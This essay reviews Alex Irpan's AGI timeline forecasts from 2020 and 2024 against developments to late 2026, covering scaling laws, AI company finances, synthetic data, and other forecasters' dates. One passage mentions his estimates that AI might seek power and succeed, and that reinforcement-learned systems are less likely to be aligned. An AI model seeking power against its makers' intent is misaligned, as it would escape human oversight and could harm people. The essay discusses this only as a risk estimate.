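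He mentions one warning sign, which is that the scaling laws from Kaplan's group begin to contradict each other near 10^12 parameters, less than six times the size of GPT-3. Under one law, a model's error falls with training compute C as roughly C^−0.05. Under another, the error has a floor that depends on the amount of data, D, and falls as roughly D^−0.1. When compute is used most efficiently, data grows only as C^0.27, so the floor falls as about C^−0.03. The predicted error falls faster than the floor and would eventually drop below it, which is impossible. The group's estimate of where this happens is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction.

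Irpan took this to mean that larger models would keep improving at a different rate. Much of the problem was in the recipe, which the Chinchilla team corrected. Gundlach and colleagues note that later researchers also blamed the small size of the Kaplan group's models and some uncounted parameters. In the Chinchilla recipe, data grows as about C^0.5. The floor then falls as C^−0.05, at about the same rate as the predicted error, and the contradiction mostly disappears.

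Larger models would need more data, and Irpan expected some of it to come from sound and images. OpenAI had already used large Transformers to generate music with MuseNet and pictures with Image GPT. Neither model was the best of its kind, but if one design could handle text, sound and images separately, Irpan saw no reason not to train it on all three together. He regarded scaled-up versions of existing models as a lower bound on what would be possible in 10 or 20 years, since designs would improve too.

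### "Trying Hard To Say No"

If someone had asked Irpan in 2015 how to build AGI, he would have had "no earthly idea". By 2020 he could see a route that might work with luck, which he calls the biggest shift in his thinking. He sets it out in an exercise called "Trying Hard To Say No". Instead of listing reasons why AGI can't come soon, he assumes that it does, works out what would have to be true, and asks whether that sounds reasonable. There would be little time for a wholly new approach, so early AGI would have to come from scaling existing models, and scaling needs money. The chain runs roughly like this:

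1. Somebody builds a tool on a model at least as large as GPT-3, and it raises productivity as much as the first spreadsheets did.
2. Businesses pay enough for it to cover the cost of training and running the model.
3. The revenue attracts investment and buys hardware, which makes larger training runs possible.
4. Larger models learn from text, images and sound together, and pick up things like object tracking and intuitive physics from images alone.
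5. Researchers in many fields settle on the few methods that keep improving with compute, and so learn more from one another.

For the third step, Irpan borrowed an idea from cloud computing, where companies buy extra machines for busy periods and rent them out the rest of the time. An AI company could buy extra hardware for peaks in customer demand and let its researchers use it when demand is low. He thought this was already happening. Google began designing its own AI chip, the TPU, after realising in 2013 that its neural networks might otherwise force it to double its data centres.

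The last step also had precedents. Networks designed for images had proved useful in genomics and music, and researchers had applied Transformers to video. Older specialised methods, such as parse trees for translation, had fallen out of use. A model that handled language, speech and vision would lack only the senses tied to a body, such as touch and taste, and Irpan doubted that intelligence depends on them.

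He thought the whole chain was unlikely, because so much has to go right, but worth taking seriously. He didn't give it a probability. If "soon" means by 2035, the chain's probability can't exceed the 10% he gave to AGI arriving by then in any way. Five independent, equally likely steps would each need a chance of about 63% to reach 10% together. But the steps aren't independent, because early success makes later steps more likely. For example, a company with paying customers can afford more experiments with images and sound.

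### Who paid for the hardware

By late 2026 the useful product existed, and it centred on coding. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that Anthropic had cornered the corporate market with its coding tools, and that OpenAI's president said most of his company's revenue now came from businesses.

Whether the product paid for itself depends on the company. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the figure a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. The loss was growing in dollars but shrinking relative to revenue. Investors have to cover the loss, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI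 was raising more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Anthropic comes much closer to Irpan's second step. In the same quarter, it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, though Dina notes that it counts sales through cloud partners more generously than OpenAI does. Its filing for a stock market listing also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains was almost entirely an accounting effect of its rising share value. By his reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and it took in more cash than it paid out in the first half of the year.

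Anthropic's customers have covered most of its costs so far, but its plans depend on much faster growth. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, which is nearly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Much of the hardware belongs to larger companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's xAI, planned to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the third-quarter rate, would cover about 13% of that even if they had no other costs. The comparison is rough, since the five companies also sell AI and use some of the equipment for older businesses. But all of them except Microsoft invested more in that quarter than their operations brought in. The companies are paying for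 this with profits from their established businesses and, increasingly, with borrowed money.

Irpan's link between revenue and hardware has therefore held, but companies bought much of the hardware in expectation of future revenue. This let training runs grow sooner than customers' payments alone would have allowed. It also means growth could stop if lenders and shareholders lose patience, even while the products keep selling.

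### Why he moved only a few years

Irpan didn't think GPT-3 alone justified a large change in his view of what was possible. Transfer learning had disappointed him, and he thought unsupervised learning might prove much harder outside language. For these reasons, and because many things had to go right in his scenario, he shortened his timelines by only a few years.

A LessWrong reader found that too cautious and asked why Irpan gave AGI only a 10% chance by 2035 if 65% of the progress will come from compute. The reader expected a dollar to buy 20 to 100 times as much compute by then, and thought training budgets could easily grow 1,000-fold. The reader suspected that Irpan overestimated the computing power of the brain.

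The suspicion is odd, since Irpan rejects forecasts based on the brain. But without them he has no estimate of how much compute AGI needs, so he can't turn growth in compute into a date. The reader doesn't supply an estimate either. Even with vast amounts of compute, AGI might still lack the 35% that has to come from algorithms, so a 10% chance by 2035 doesn't contradict the 65% share.

The reader was right to expect enormous growth in training compute, however, and underestimated its speed. The reader's figures multiply to a 20,000- to 100,000-fold increase by 2035, or 1.9 to 2.2 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year for notable models. At that rate, training compute would have grown about 280 times in the four years to 2024, compared with 14 to 22 times at the reader's rates. If the faster pace continued, the increase the reader expected by 2035 would arrive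 in 2027 or 2028.

The growth in training compute may not have continued. According to the Epoch AI essay, capabilities improved over the past year without much of it, and Redwood Research expected the growth to slow by around 2029 as money or chip factories ran short. Even so, the growth up to 2024 makes the reader's case stronger than it looked in 2020. Irpan's caution was mostly about whether scaling would work, and he didn't estimate how fast companies would scale if it did.

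## The 2024 revision and the record to December 2026

Irpan revised his forecast in January 2024, a little over a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He kept his definition of AGI and the years by which he gave it a 50% and a 90% chance of arriving, and brought only the earlier part of the forecast forward.

| Chance that AGI exists | 2020 forecast | 2024 forecast | Yearly chance since the previous date, 2024 forecast |
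| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | by 2035 | by 2028 | 2.6% |
| 25% | none given | by 2035 | 2.6% |
| 50% | by 2045 | by 2045 | 4.0% |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 | 6.2% |

The last column gives the yearly chance, calculated as for the earlier forecasts. It now rises by about half at 2035, where it previously jumped eightfold. Most of the change concerns the near future. The 2020 percentages implied a chance of just under 3% for the four years from 2024 to 2028, and Irpan now gave those years 10%.

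### Why only the early dates moved

Irpan had been weighing two theories. In one, the scaling hypothesis was right, and engineers would overcome the practical obstacles to AGI fairly soon. In the other, scaling would stop producing progress before AGI, which would come much later because it needed ideas that were far from current methods and would take a long time to find. By 2024 he thought the evidence favoured scaling, and he raised his estimate of the chance that AGI would come soon.

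This explains the new 10% year better than the unchanged 50% year. Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2045 if scaling is enough and a 20% chance if it isn't. An overall chance of 50% then implies a 43% chance that scaling is enough. Someone who raises that 43% to 60% should raise the overall chance to 62%. Irpan could keep his 50% if he had learned only that scaling works faster than he thought, or if he now thought AGI by 2045 was less likely without scaling being enough, but he gives neither as a reason.

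He also raised the share of progress he credited to compute from 65% to roughly 80%, which lowered the share for algorithms from 35% to roughly 20%. He still thought ideas mattered, especially chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On the same assumptions as for his 2020 split, the smaller share for algorithms removes 43% of the work left for researchers, which would move a median of 2045 to about 2036. His median didn't move, probably because a round number based on gut feeling is easier to leave alone than to recompute.

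### How Irpan marked his own forecast

Irpan gives himself full credit for predicting the importance of scale: "I totally called it." He is nearly as pleased with his 2020 scenario in which a useful product pays for larger models. He had called that scenario unlikely, "and then everything I thought was unlikely came true".

"Everything" is too strong, even by his own account. The scenario began with a tool as important to business as the first spreadsheets, but he says ChatGPT was not a huge productivity booster, only useful enough that people would pay for it. Next, the tool had to make a profit after the costs of training and running the model. He had heard that Microsoft was losing $20 per user on its Copilot assistant and that the image generator Midjourney was already profitable, and he guessed that most AI services could make money but were run at a loss in order to grow. The investment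 had certainly arrived, and so had models that handled text and images together.

He also hadn't foreseen how many people would do research on models they rent over the internet, which widens the pool of people with ideas. And he had much less reason to be disappointed with transfer learning than before. Researchers used to get excited if training a model on five tasks helped it learn a sixth faster, but large language models could attempt a wide range of tasks with no extra training.

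Irpan's clearest mistake was thinking in 2020 that it would be very hard to change GPT-3's training so that the model pursued a user's aims. Developers were able to keep the training objective, predicting the next token, and change the examples to instructions followed by good answers. The result may only imitate a system that follows instructions, but Irpan thinks the imitation is close enough to the real thing.

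He adds that this tuning let a model with 1.5 billion parameters outperform an untuned one with 175 billion, which made ChatGPT possible with the compute of the time. He gets two details slightly wrong. The smallest model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, has 1.3 billion parameters. The version that outperformed GPT-3 in the paper's main comparison had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people would rank highly.

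Irpan makes a stronger claim, that supervised examples alone were enough. He tells readers to ignore the RLHF results on the paper's chart and adds a line between the small supervised model and the much larger untuned one. But the chart compares those two only indirectly, since it shows how often people preferred each model's answers to those of a third, the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. RLHF also contributed a lot to the paper's main results. People preferred the largest InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

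The 2020 guess was still wrong. RLHF does change the training objective, as Irpan had expected somebody would need to, but OpenAI had it working within two years.

### Data from the models themselves

In the 2024 post, Irpan again assumed that AGI comes soon and looked for a way it could happen. This time he took the cycle of products, funding and larger models as given and asked what could still make scaling fail. He said he knew too little about hardware to discuss it and assumed it would keep improving, so he focused on data.

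AI companies had already trained on most of the public internet and were paying for more data. For instance, Adobe advertised for 500 to 1,000 photographs of bananas in real-life situations. Buying data by hand won't improve models much, because error falls slowly as data grows. With the exponent of about 0.1 from Kaplan's scaling laws, halving a language model's error takes roughly 1,000 times as much text.

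Irpan hoped for something like self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and learns from the moves that win. This turns compute into data. Self-play had worked only in narrow settings, usually games with at most a few hundred pieces or characters, a reliable score and a simulation that ran faster than real time. He thought language models might be ready for a version of it, with a conversation as the game, text as the moves and a second model to score the answers. People would then give direct feedback only to get new uses started and to spot-check the data. Early signs that this could work included a finding that GPT-4 labelled data about as accurately as paid online workers. Irpan admits that his whole picture relies heavily on this idea and that its returns might diminish.

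Scoring looks like the method's weak point. The rules of a game determine who won, but a model that scores conversation can miss the same errors as the model it is scoring. The method should therefore work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, fits that expectation. OpenAI trained it to explore long chains of thought before answering. In a December 2024 post about the model, Irpan notes that people preferred it to the earlier GPT-4o for programming and calculation but not for simple text editing. The wider question was still open in mid-2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Eli Lifland cites data as a reason to expect slower progress than the group's forecasting model predicts, particularly if developers can't fully rely on synthetic data.

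Irpan's main interest in o1 was that it let developers scale up the compute used to answer a question, as well as the compute used in training. He cites a study of the board game Hex, in which 15 times as much compute during play could replace 10 times as much in training. A single move uses so little compute that he likens the trade to saving a million dollars on training by spending one more cent per answer. He expects the trade to be several orders of magnitude worse on messy real problems. The extra cent is also spent on every answer, so it adds up to a million dollars after 100 million answers. The trade is therefore much more worthwhile for a hard research question than for a popular chatbot. But it gives developers a way to keep scaling if training runs stop growing.

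### Objections to scaling

In an appendix to the January 2024 post, Irpan replies to people who had read his drafts. He had noticed that the optimists all argued that larger models would solve the remaining problems, while every sceptic had a different reason for doubt.

Some worried that AI-written text on the web would spoil the training data for later models. Irpan thought this would matter for a while, then fade once filtered AI text became good enough to train on. He assumed that training on model-generated data works, so his reply can't reassure anyone who doubts that.

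Others argued that recent progress had been unusually fast because researchers were using up an overhang, a stock of good ideas that nobody had yet put together, so extrapolating from that period would lead people to expect too much. Irpan agrees that there were fewer overhangs in 2024 than in 2020, but says the argument can't predict when the next one will appear. That alone is a reason for uncertainty rather than an earlier date. But o1 was soon an example of a previously unused idea. Irpan had read the Hex study when it came out and liked it, but failed to think through its implications.

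A friend pointed out to Irpan that scaling is itself hard. Meta's language model OPT fell short of expectations, and its team kept a detailed log of the problems, including strange spikes inside the network that they traced to an accidental software upgrade. Such problems might eventually become unmanageable. Irpan finds this unlikely, given how well scaling has gone and how the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project scaled up their technologies, though he concedes that he has no specific argument against the possibility. People also remember those two projects because they succeeded.

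The objection about physical work is harder to dismiss because it follows from his own definition. AGI has to do 95% of valuable work, but much of that work is physical, and most training data is text and images gathered without a body. Irpan doubts that intelligence requires physical experience but accepts that doing real jobs well probably does. He hoped that models could generate the missing robot data, an answer that again relies on synthetic data. He had also co-led AutoRT, a project meant partly to collect more real robot data. He says he would much rather have "a dumb physical assistant than a superintelligent software assistant".

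### Irpan's later statements

A few months later, in August 2024, Irpan announced that he was leaving robotics himself to join Google DeepMind's safety team. One reason was that he expected software-only agents to work first in any future with general-purpose robots, and he wanted to work where those agents were being developed.

He described his timelines as faster than the general public's and slower than those of people building the leading language models. Some people had told him that "10% chance in 5 years" was crazily high, and others that it was crazily low. He thought current methods had a low chance of leading to superhuman AI, but a higher one than he was comfortable with. This fits the January forecast, since he had given an early arrival of AGI only a small probability and superhuman AI is a higher bar. He had once put the risk of AI wrecking everything at around 2%, by multiplying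 his estimates for a chain of questions, such as how likely AI is to seek power and to succeed. He was more worried in his December post on o1. There he guessed that a system trained mostly on human examples was 5 to 50 times as likely to be aligned, meaning to want what its makers intend, as an equally capable one trained mostly by reinforcement learning.

Irpan's 2026 posts contain no new probabilities. In *Eleven Years Later* (2026), the blog's August anniversary post, he writes that AI keeps doing more concerning things "without obvious signs of slowing down". In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (2026), from March, he supports Anthropic's lawsuit against the US government and calls AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. In the third post about AI, *AI Will Not Make Your Job Chill*, from May, he predicts that AI will first take over parts of many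 jobs while people work as hard as ever on the rest, and that some jobs will then disappear once AI can do everything they require. He gives no years for these predictions, so his January 2024 forecast appears to be his latest.

### AI against the definition in late 2026

Desk work is the easier half of Irpan's test. AI has probably changed programming more than any other desk work, and Irpan wrote in the May post that it was now irresponsible to write code from scratch at work. Judged by the tasks his job involved in 2020, AI has taken over a substantial part of it. He was no less busy, because the remaining work had expanded.

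METR measures AI progress in software by how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), as of April 2026 the longest tasks that any model completed 80% of the time were those that took an expert 1.5 hours. By 8 May, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had raised this to 3.1 hours, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert in the institute's survey predicted for the end of the year. Developers have released stronger models since then. But a model that succeeds 80% of the time still fails one task in five, so someone has to check its work.

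Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use a stricter test for software. They count AI as an "Automated Coder" once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In mid-2026 they still expected this to be some way off. If AI cannot yet replace the programmers at the companies that build it, it is unlikely to match people at 95% of all desk work.

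Physical work is probably further behind. When Irpan left robotics in 2024, he wrote that exceeding human ability was not the field's bottleneck, and that methods in which robots imitate examples had largely displaced the reinforcement learning he preferred. People still do plenty of the work in warehouses that use robots. In the May post, Irpan notes that Amazon sets quotas of 300 to 400 items an hour at sites with robots, up from 100, and that workers there suffer more injuries. Neither observation covers the newest robots, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

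Physical jobs make up far more than 5% of the economy, so AI falls short of Irpan's threshold unless robots can do most of them, even if software can do every desk job. So far, software agents seem to have come first, as Irpan expected, though he wished for the opposite order.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Other forecasters mostly leave physical work out, which makes their targets easier than Irpan's in that respect.

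| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irpan, January 2024 | 95% of economically valuable work, including physical work | 10% by 2028, 50% by 2045 |
| Median expert, spring 2026 | better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Median superforecaster, spring 2026 | the same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Scott Alexander, June 2026 | able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 |
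| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | in two to three years |

The experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting) answered the Forecasting Research Institute's survey in April and May. To count as AGI in the survey, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that AGI has arrived.

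The panel's dates assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Half of that 80% falls by 2050 and a quarter by 2039, so the overall chance is roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. These figures are rough because the medians for different questions may come from different people. If the yearly chance stays constant between Irpan's dates, his forecast implies 64% by 2050 and 36% by 2039. He therefore expects AGI considerably sooner than the panel does, even though his AGI also has to do physical work. The panel's definition requires top performance in every occupation, which may explain part of the gap.

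Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave his 25% in *My AI Opinions*. In the comments, a reader offered to bet $10 against $10,000 that unemployment among college graduates would be above 20% at the end of 2027. The reply was that this wasn't the claim, and that anyone who expects AI to do 90% of knowledge work should be willing to bet on more than that. Adoption lags behind ability, so the bet might not show whether the forecast was right.

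Kokotajlo's date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which made it earlier than his previous date of late 2029. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made its dates slightly earlier again and presents a simple model. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes coding at the leading companies about twice as fast. In the model, the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to coding about 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That takes about 21 months, so counting from mid-2026 gives spring 2028.

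Estimates of the present speed range from 1.04 times in a METR study, which METR thinks is too low, to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic staff. Starting from 1.2 times, the high end of METR's range, postpones the date by about a year, and starting from 4 times brings it forward by about eight months. The doubling time matters more. If it were ten months, the wait would be three and a half years. The group's main evidence for its estimate of the doubling time is how staff at one company rated their own productivity over seven months.

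These forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it. Irpan doesn't state this assumption. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

DeepMind co-founder Hassabis shortened his AGI forecast from "three to five years" to "two to three years" in an October interview with The Wall Street Journal, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026). He attached no probability to the new range. Irpan, who also works at DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2029 at about one in eight in his last published forecast.
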